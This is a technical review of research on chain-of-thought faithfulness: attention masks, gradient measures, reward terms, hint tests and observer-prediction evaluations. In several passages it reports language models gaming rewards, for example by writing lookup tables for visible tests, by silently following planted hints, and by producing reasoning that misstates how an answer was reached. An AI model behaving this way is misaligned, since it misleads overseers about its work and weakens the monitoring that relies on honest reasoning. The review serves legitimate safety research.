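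About 35% of the reasoning on the programming problems contained copies of the model's output, but deleting them reduced the monitor's detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The reward does little to discourage copying. On a sample of science questions, replacing the reasoning with a bare answer earned about the same reward.

None of the four studies measured how well people could recover the result. The people who run the financial workflows told Rodriguez and colleagues that the explanations were comprehensible, but this wasn't a formal test.

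### Carrying the result without causing it

A reader can recover an answer from reasoning that had no effect on it, so two of the studies also tested whether the model's answers depended on its reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that REMUL made Qwen3-14B's accuracy somewhat more sensitive to both changes on average. Hase and Potts altered the questions but left the reasoning intact, so their main test doesn't measure whether the answers depended on the reasoning.

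Anwar and colleagues cut the reasoning off at several points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probabilities of different outcomes moved. On the programming problems, this effect was six times as large after training as before, but it didn't increase on three benchmarks of harmful requests. On one of them, HarmBench, it fell by almost two-thirds, which means the answer depended less on the reasoning, yet the monitor's accuracy at predicting from the reasoning whether the answer would be safe rose from 63% to 79%.

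## Making the answer depend on the explanation

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the prompt can influence the answer in two ways. In the *mediated path*, the prompt shapes the explanation, which then determines the answer. In the *direct path*, the model works out the answer from the prompt, which is still in its context, without using the explanation. If the direct path is good enough to produce correct answers, rewarding correct answers does not constrain what the explanation says.

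Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithfulness as the absence of a direct path. For a prompt *x*, an explanation *o* and an answer *y*, they require

P(*y* | *x*, *o*) = P(*y* | *o*)

Once the explanation is fixed, changing the prompt must not change the answer's probability. To test the model that answers "not prime" out of habit after writing "221 is 13 × 17", an experimenter could keep that explanation but replace the earlier examples in the prompt with ones whose answer is "prime". If the model now answers "prime", it was using the direct path from the prompt to the answer.

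An answer can depend on the explanation even if the explanation leaves out what shaped the answer. For example, the model could begin its explanation with "221 is not prime" out of habit, then copy those words into its answer.

This approach can't help with explanations written after the answer, because the answer can't depend on them. For those, developers can still train the model to match the verified output, or reward it for disclosing what influenced the answer.

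### Hiding the prompt from the answer

The obvious way to block the direct path is to stop the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe an attention mask that does this for Go, with the text divided into board, explanation and claim.

| Tokens | Can attend to the board? | Can attend to the explanation? | Can attend to other claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Earlier tokens only | No | No |
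| Explanation | Yes | Earlier tokens only | No |
| Claim | No | Yes, within a window | No |

Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. If a claim token's scores are 2 for a board token and 1 for an explanation token, the weights are 73% and 27%. The mask adds −∞ to the board token's score, which makes its weight zero and gives the explanation token 100%.

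Ananthula and Kumarappan used this mask when they trained GPT-OSS on Go positions, but they report no run without it for that experiment, so its effect there is unknown.

The mask also leaves a gap, because the explanation's hidden states can still take in information from the board. In the first layer, the hidden state for a word like "the" can collect information about who is winning, and in the second layer it can pass that information to the claim without it ever appearing in the explanation's words. The same thing probably happened in the masked variant of the code experiment. Even meaningless text can carry information this way. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that probes could recover information about a problem's answer from the hidden states of a fixed list of animal names placed after the question.

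To close the gap, developers can delete the prompt once the model has written its explanation, and recompute the explanation's hidden states without it. The prompt can then affect the answer only through the explanation's words, so the equation above holds by construction. But the explanation has to restate everything needed to produce the answer. If it says only "So the second option is right", the model can't tell what that option was. Wang, Yao and colleagues report that masking gave better accuracy than deletion and better scores on their tests of faithfulness. They count information in the explanation's hidden states as part of the mediated path. This definition is reasonable for studying the model's computation, but it doesn't help someone who can read only the words.

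### Teaching the answer to follow the explanation

A model trained with the prompt always visible may answer badly when a mask hides it. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on four kinds of example before applying their mask.

| Prompt | Explanation | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| Original | Argues for a different answer | The different answer |
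| Original plus a misleading cue | Original | Original |
| Empty | Original | Original |

Only the first kind trains the model to write the explanation as well as the answer. In the others, the loss covers only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to produce the misleading arguments in the second row.

Those arguments make the direct path useless during training. Each prompt appears once with each of two answers, so a model that ignores the explanation can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. Using the explanation can bring the loss close to zero.

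Across three models and four benchmarks, the full method improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the strongest competing method, and its accuracy was competitive. Some of the faithfulness gain may come from practice, because one of the tests swaps in an explanation for a different answer, which is almost exactly the training exercise in the second row. That exercise also teaches the model to follow a bad argument to a wrong answer, which may be undesirable if the model's own reasoning is often wrong.

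Earlier systems used two models. In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a frozen model with 20 billion parameters writes an argument for each option, and a much smaller model chooses an option. Training makes the smaller model less confident when the researchers hide the arguments or randomly replace some of their words. FRODO (*Making Reasoning Matter*, 2024) also uses separate modules to write the reasoning and to answer, and trains the answering module to rely on the reasoning. In both systems, the answering model can still see the question, so it could answer without using the reasoning.

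### Measuring the direct and the mediated path

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure both paths with gradients. For each token, they compute *g*, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's input vector. A large *g* means that a slight change to the token would change the answer's probability a lot. They then take two shares of the total:

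Direct effect = Σ_prompt *g* / Σ_all *g*

Necessity = Σ_explanation *g* / Σ_all *g*

If *g* sums to 30 over the prompt, 60 over the explanation and 10 over the answer, the direct effect is 0.3 and the necessity is 0.6. A faithful explanation should have a low direct effect and high necessity. It should also be *sufficient*, which is measured by how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the explanation.

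They also tried masking, which estimates the direct effect by hiding the prompt from the answer and measuring how far the answer's probabilities move, and estimates necessity by hiding the explanation instead. The masked estimate of the direct effect became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answers, as models often are after reinforcement learning. It also misses the gap described above, because the explanation's hidden states still carry information from the prompt. The gradient captures this gap because it follows every route from the prompt's tokens to the answer, including the one through those hidden states. But the gradient measures are sums, so a longer explanation can have a larger share simply because it has more tokens.

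Jia and colleagues tested the measures on science questions where a hint had changed a model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Both gradient measures and the sufficiency measure rated Qwen as more faithful, but the masked estimate of necessity wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher. This is weak validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

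### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues then used the idea in training. The model writes its responses with normal attention, a verifier scores them, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual. Only the last step, updating the weights with those advantages, is different.

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't attend to the prompt |
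| Gradient mask | The answer attends to the prompt as usual, but no gradient flows back along those connections |
| CoT Gradient | The weights learn only from what they compute at the explanation's positions |
| FACT | A small, deliberately harmful disturbance makes the prompt's hidden states less reliable |

CoT Gradient keeps only the part of the gradient that comes from the explanation's positions. Suppose a model earns a reward by copying a hint from the prompt into its answer. Ordinary training strengthens the computation at the answer's position that retrieved the hint. CoT Gradient drops that part of the update and keeps the part from the explanation, where the model may have written the hint down. The separation isn't complete, because every position uses the same weights.

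### Hints and lookup tables

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guess substantially more often, although overall accuracy mostly stayed near 75%. CoT Gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong, so in this experiment it reduced the model's reliance on the guess too.

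A "mention" here means only that the explanation contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, any explanation that reaches the correct answer will contain that number, whether or not the model used the guess. Even when the guess is wrong, writing the number down doesn't reveal that it came from the professor.

In a second, more convincing test, Jia and colleagues changed the number in either the prompt or the explanation and measured how much each change shifted the answer's probabilities. Their score is the explanation's effect minus the prompt's effect, divided by the sum of the two. For example, effects of 0.3 for the explanation and 0.1 for the prompt give 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means that the prompt had more influence than the explanation. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks.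 FACT improved it less consistently.

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. With every method, it soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it often wrote a *lookup table*, a program that recognizes the visible test inputs and returns the stored answers. The reasoning almost never contained the table under ordinary training, but it did far more often under CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT. The same was true for a model with 12 billion parameters.

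The gradient mask made no difference here. It stops training from strengthening the answer's connections to the prompt but leaves existing connections in place, and those may be enough for the model to copy visible test cases.

A lookup table in the reasoning gives someone monitoring the model useful evidence of cheating, but it doesn't make the prose match the program. In the example Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning from all three successful methods describes ordinary bugs, then includes the phrase "a corrected version" followed by the table.

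The third experiment tested whether the benefit carried over to hints when the model had never seen any in training. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems without hints, then tested on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. Disclosure of the hints declined during ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient, the reasoning implicitly revealed the hint in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it.

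Jia and colleagues couldn't use the two masks in this experiment because they needed too much memory. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a response of 10,000, a full table of attention weights has about 121 million entries for each attention head in each layer. Efficient attention software avoids storing that table, but it doesn't support these masks.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Where Jia and colleagues change the update, Yu and colleagues change the reward. They first define two measures of an explanation's quality.

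*Causal importance* shows how much the answer's probability changes as the explanation unfolds. The experimenter cuts the explanation off after each token *k*, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability *pₖ* of the answer it eventually gave. With *T* tokens in the full explanation,

Causal importance = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*pₖ*, *p_T*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a 95% probability from the first word, causal importance is zero. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the explanation and 95% for the second, each token in the first half contributes 0.495 (using natural logarithms), and the average over all tokens is about 0.25.

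*Sufficiency* uses GPT-4o-mini as a reader. The experimenter deletes the answer wherever it appears in the explanation, then asks the reader to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without. The explanation scores 1 if the reader gives the same answer both times, even if that answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the formula also counts two replies of "no answer found" as agreement.

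As with the other reader-based rewards, an explanation can be sufficient without having influenced the answer. Vague notes can also change the model's answer but mean nothing to the reader.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with 20,000 examples per task, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. On one kind of logic puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, instead of any reasoning.

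Results were better on hard mathematics problems, where causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve explanations when the model needs to reason to get the answers right.

### A little imitation first

Yu and colleagues used o3-mini to write step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied the usual reward. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

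| Examples imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even a few examples made a large difference to sufficiency. Accuracy reached only about 30% without imitation, but roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. We can't attribute the extra accuracy to the answer depending more on the reasoning, because the examples also showed the model how to solve the tasks.

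### Adding the two measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of the measures to the reward, without any imitation:

*r* = *r*_answer + α × sufficiency, or *r* = *r*_answer + β × causal importance

A weight of 1 worked best for both extra rewards. Each generally raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the reward for answers alone. Three further runs with β = 0.8 confirmed this for causal importance, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. On tasks that the model almost never solved, the extra rewards didn't reliably help it solve more.

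The extra reward can provide a training signal even when every response in a group is correct, as long as only some of the explanations are sufficient. But if its weight is 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient explanation gets the same total reward as a right answer with an insufficient one.

A model could also earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its explanation, because the reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and still found an improvement. A model could raise its causal importance score without changing the finished explanation, by becoming less certain whenever someone cuts the explanation short. They didn't test for this.

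### Rewarding attention to the reasoning

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to estimate how much each part of the reasoning matters. The method first adds an offset of −0.4 to the attention scores for every reasoning token, which weakens the reasoning's influence on the answer. It then keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the offsets for 200 steps to restore the answer's original probability. The offsets for tokens that the answer needs should move back towards zero, while the others can stay negative. The method turns the result into a reward and adds it to the reward for a correct answer during GRPO training.

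The published formula doesn't fit this description. It divides each adjusted number by −0.4 and averages the results, so a token that stays at −0.4 scores 1, while one that returns to −0.1 scores 0.25. As written, the formula gives the highest reward when the answer doesn't need the reasoning. The formula probably has the wrong sign, or the code reverses it elsewhere.

Whatever the exact reward was, Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning became much shorter than with a reward for answers alone.

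| Test | Reward | Average tokens of reasoning | At least one correct answer in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Answers only | 186.6 | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | Answers and attention | 104.4 | 89.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Answers only | 240.0 | 78.5% |
| MMLU | Answers and attention | 129.5 | 78.6% |

The accuracy figures could fail to show a small loss, because a model needs only one success in four attempts. Höth and colleagues did not test faithfulness. They regard influence on the answer as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also warn that their reward may discourage a model from writing "Wait, let me rethink" when it has made a mistake.

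### When the model doesn't need its reasoning

Making the answer depend on the explanation can improve accuracy only if the explanation contributes something. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

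For the first group, reasoning is at best an extra step. If a model is right 90% of the time when it answers directly and 80% when it relies on what it has written, preventing direct answers would lower its accuracy by up to 10 points. Experiments so far have found little loss of this kind, but most only encouraged dependence and left the prompt visible when the model answered. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' comparison, deleting the prompt, the strictest option, led to lower accuracy than masking it.

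On an easy task, the model can also comply simply by working out the answer from the prompt, writing it in the explanation and copying it from there. For selection sort's running time, even "Computes the sum of a list in O(n²) time" would be enough, which misdescribes the algorithm but contains the right answer. The sufficiency reward at least gives no direct credit for stating the answer, because the reader never sees the answer.

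## Testing whether the training worked

Each training objective has a score that should rise during training, such as a probe's accuracy or a reader's success rate. A model can often raise that score without writing better explanations, so developers need other tests to find out what it has learned. The table lists five kinds of tests, starting with those that reveal least about how the model reached its answer.

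| Test | What a pass shows | Training that can raise the score without improving the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property from the explanation's hidden states | The information is there while the model writes | A hidden-state loss, because the output layer may ignore what the probe detects |
| The text agrees with the verified output | The explanation matches, at least on inputs like these | Imitation of templates, or a reward for stating the result, because the rest of the prose can still be wrong |
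| The text follows a changed input | The explanation responds to the input, not just to habit | A reward for mentioning an inserted word, because the model can copy the word without saying what it did |
| The text helps an observer predict the model's answers to new inputs | The explanation conveys something about how the model decides | A reward based on a reader's predictions, because the answers may simply become easier to predict |
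| Changing the text or its hidden states changes the answer | The answer depends on the explanation | A reward for causal importance, because the model may become easier to unsettle |

This order is only a rough guide, since a model can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. The model that copies "221 is not prime" from its explanation into its answer passes the last test, but its explanation won't help predict its answer about 223. An explanation written after the answer always fails the last test, even if it accurately describes what happened.

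A score becomes much weaker evidence once a developer has trained a model on it, as is also true with lie detectors. The first test therefore needs a new probe, fitted to the frozen model after training.

### An explainer that follows the function's name

Suppose a developer has trained a model to state a program's running time and explain it in prose. The verifier runs each program on longer and longer lists and measures how fast the number of steps grows.

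The developer tests the model on 100 new programs, then edits each program so that its running time changes but the names stay the same. One function, "has_duplicate", originally compares every pair of elements. The edited version checks each element against a set of those already seen, which takes O(n) time. The model now correctly outputs O(n), but its explanation still reads "Compares every pair of elements, in O(n²) time."

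| Test (invented results) | Programs | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe decodes the running time from the explanation's hidden states | 97 of 100 | Yes |
| The prose agrees with the verified claim | 95 of 100 | Yes |
| After the edit, the prose gives the new running time | 12 of 100 | No |

The developer should conclude that the prose doesn't reliably describe the code. It probably follows the function's name, which happened to match the right running time in the unedited programs. Renaming the functions without changing the code would test this, because prose that described the code would stay the same.

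If the structured claims were right for most of the edited programs, the model computed the new running time but didn't state it in the prose, so a stronger hidden-state loss is unlikely to help. The training data should instead include programs that share a name but differ in running time, so that inferring the running time from the name is no longer rewarded. The developer should then repeat the test with kinds of edit that weren't used in training, in case the model has only learned to recognize the familiar ones.

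### What a missing hint shows

Hint tests also check whether the text reflects a change to the input. Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a few sentences can't describe everything in a computation spread across many layers, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may just be incomplete.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed the answer, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of their explanations. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the right option in worked examples.

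They then applied other tests to these silent explanations. On one set of science questions with black squares, replacing Llama-3.2-3B's explanation with three dots changed its answer in 58 of 95 cases, so the answer often depended on the text. But on another dataset with the professor's hint, the same replacement did not change Gemma-3-4B's answer in any of 83 cases.

They also gave the models the original question, without the hint, followed by an explanation written when the hint was present. They measured the *indirect effect*:

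P(hinted answer | original question, explanation written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original explanation)

For the three small models, the professor's hint had a positive indirect effect on every dataset, so part of its influence passed through explanations that never mentioned it.

Their main new measure is *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that had switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint,

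faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They average this over the questions. For example, if 4 of 40 explanations mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%.

With the professor's hint, Gemma's faithful@16 was close to 90%, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two hints, although a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three. Zaman and Srivastava take the increases as evidence that many explanations that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

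A defender of hint tests can reply that faithful@k has to rise with *k* whenever some explanations mention the hint and others don't. Chance alone could produce both the steep curves and the flat ones, contrary to Zaman and Srivastava's arguments that random disclosure would not produce a steady rise and that it would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. If a model disclosed one hint at random 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, faithful@16 would be about 81% for the first and 1.6% for the second. The measure also can't show that a limit on length caused the omissions, because it samples more explanations without making any of them longer.

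Another weakness is that the language model that judged the explanations made many errors. In a sample of 100 cases labelled by hand, only 36% of the explanations it marked as disclosing the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. It also wrongly marked about 11% of the explanations that did not disclose the hint. If these errors were independent, it would wrongly mark at least one in a set of 16 such explanations more than 80% of the time. The flat curves suggest that false alarms were much rarer for some hints, but errors could account for part of the rise with the professor's hint.

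The most important reply is that the explanation leaves out the hint, which isn't a minor detail lost in compression, because it changed the answer. An explanation that argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint may well carry the hint's influence, as the indirect effects show, but it would still mislead a reader about why the model chose that option. A user also normally sees only one explanation rather than the best of 16.

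Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove its explanation had nothing to do with its answer. Developers can still use hint tests to measure whether a model reports a known influence, a use that Zaman and Srivastava accept. Faithful@k is also useful before training because, with *k* set to the GRPO group size, it estimates how often a group will contain a disclosure to reinforce.

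In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to hint tests. They expect more capable models to fall for hints less often, which would leave few failures to detect. The Redwood Research replication on thirty models suggests this hasn't happened yet.

### How much explanations help an observer

Mayne and colleagues instead measured how well explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Some methods in earlier sections use this measure as a reward, but here it is used only for evaluation. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, classifies the patient as having heart disease or not, and explains its answer. The observer, another language model, then predicts how the model will classify a second patient who differs from the first in at most two respects. The observer makes one prediction with the explanation and one without.

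The second patient comes from the same real dataset, which avoids medically impossible combinations. The study used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, including employee records and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five observers. It reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

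For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the result is 9.55/27.5, or 34.7%.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
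| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models in the study. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share of possible improvement fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other four families it fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 points. So a good argument for the same answer, written by a model with no access to the original computation, provided roughly 90% of the benefit. The remaining benefit is consistent across families and is better evidence that models have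 some information about their own decisions.

The gain from explanations also depended on the observer. The three weaker observers became 11 to 12 points more accurate, and the two stronger ones about 5 points. Without an explanation, the weaker observers too often expected the model to change its answer, and explanations roughly halved that error.

For 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. On the moral dilemmas overall, observers were less accurate with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than without them.

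A developer who uses this test before and after training should report the observer's accuracy both with and without explanations, because the normalized score alone can be misleading. Suppose training raises accuracy without explanations from 70% to 80%, and accuracy with them from 80% to 88%. The explanations now add 8 points instead of 10, but the normalized score, which is the share of possible improvement they achieve, has risen from 33% to 40%.

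### Training on one measure of faithfulness

Several tests measure whether an answer depends on its explanation, and improving a model's score on one doesn't reliably improve it on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five such measures in turn. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiments.

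Four of the measures change the text:

- *Cut short* removes a third of the reasoning.
- *Mistake added* replaces a word with its opposite and has the model continue from there.
- *Dots* replaces the reasoning with dots.
- *Reworded* paraphrases the first part and has the model write the rest again.

The score is the fall in the probability of the original answer. A large fall counts as faithful, except for rewording, where the answer should stay the same, so the ideal score is zero. The fifth measure, *unlearned*, instead trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. This takes about 20 minutes per explanation on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.04 seconds for dots.

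For each question, a model wrote 40 pieces of reasoning. The researchers then trained it either to imitate the best-scoring piece or, using DPO, to prefer that piece to the worst-scoring one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, across three models and both kinds of training. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Trained on | Cut short | Mistake added | Dots | Reworded | Unlearned |
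|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | +2.94 | −0.44 | +1.95 | −0.24 | +3.25 |
| Mistake added | +2.27 | +3.61 | +1.32 | −1.94 | +1.01 |
| Dots | +2.97 | +1.07 | +1.81 | −0.25 | +3.99 |
| Reworded | +2.28 | −0.52 | +1.99 | +0.90 | +2.14 |
| Unlearned | +2.23 | +0.29 | +2.03 | −1.88 | +4.83 |

Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in all six runs. Training on one of the four measures that change the text improved another in 45 of 72 cases, compared with about 36 expected by chance. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it did so in 51 of 72 cases, and all the averages were positive.

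Sun and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for two combinations of model and dataset. These examples are again in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Trained on | Tested on | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, LogiQA | Mistake added (DPO) | Mistake added | +14.2 | +3.5 to +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LogiQA | Mistake added (imitation) | Mistake added | −9.9 | −15.3 to −3.4 |
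| Gemma 3 4B, LogiQA | Cut short (DPO) | Unlearned | −6.6 | −9.0 to −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LogiQA | Unlearned (DPO) | Cut short | +5.5 | +1.4 to +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | Unlearned (DPO) | Mistake added | −0.1 | −9.5 to +2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | Unlearned (DPO) | Reworded | −3.2 | −7.0 to −0.8 |

In the second row, training the model to imitate the best-scoring reasoning lowered the score used to select that reasoning. For each model, 43 of 50 intervals exclude zero, which Sun and colleagues describe as robust transfer, but nine of those changes for Gemma and six for Llama are declines. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test questions, so results from a second training run could differ by more than the intervals indicate.

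Sun and colleagues recommend training on the unlearning measure because its benefits carried over to the other measures more consistently, but the advantage is modest. They left one Llama run out of the LogiQA totals because it had done badly on the other measures, even though the totals are meant to count results on those measures. With that run included, training on unlearning improved the four text measures in 36 of 48 cases (75%), while training on one of the text measures improved the other three in 96 of 144 (67%).

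A higher score didn't always mean a better explanation. In one question, a model had to choose which of four wheels would stop a car quickest. Before training, it chose the wheel with wet brake pads, but its explanation supported dry ones, which weren't an option. After training, its explanation was that wet pads grip better because water acts as a "bonding agent". The answer was still wrong, but the score on the measure that cuts the reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the false explanation now supported the answer. On the mistake measure, some of the largest gains came from explanations that had mainly become shorter.

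Combining models made the conflict between measures clearer. Sun and colleagues added together the weight changes from pairs of Llama models trained on different text measures. All six combinations scored higher than the original model on the cutting-short, added-mistakes and dots tests, but worse on the rewording test. A model that changes its answer more readily after any disturbance would show this pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rewording scores moved much less than the others. Without the rewording test, the combined models would have looked like a clear success.

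Developers should judge an objective on measures it wasn't trained on, and choose those measures before training starts. At least one should penalize a change in the answer, as the rewording measure does, because a model can do well on the others just by becoming less stable. The unlearning measure is a poor choice for explanations of programs or mathematics. Sun and colleagues warn that these explanations reuse the same numbers and operators, so making a model forget one step can damage its work on unrelated problems.
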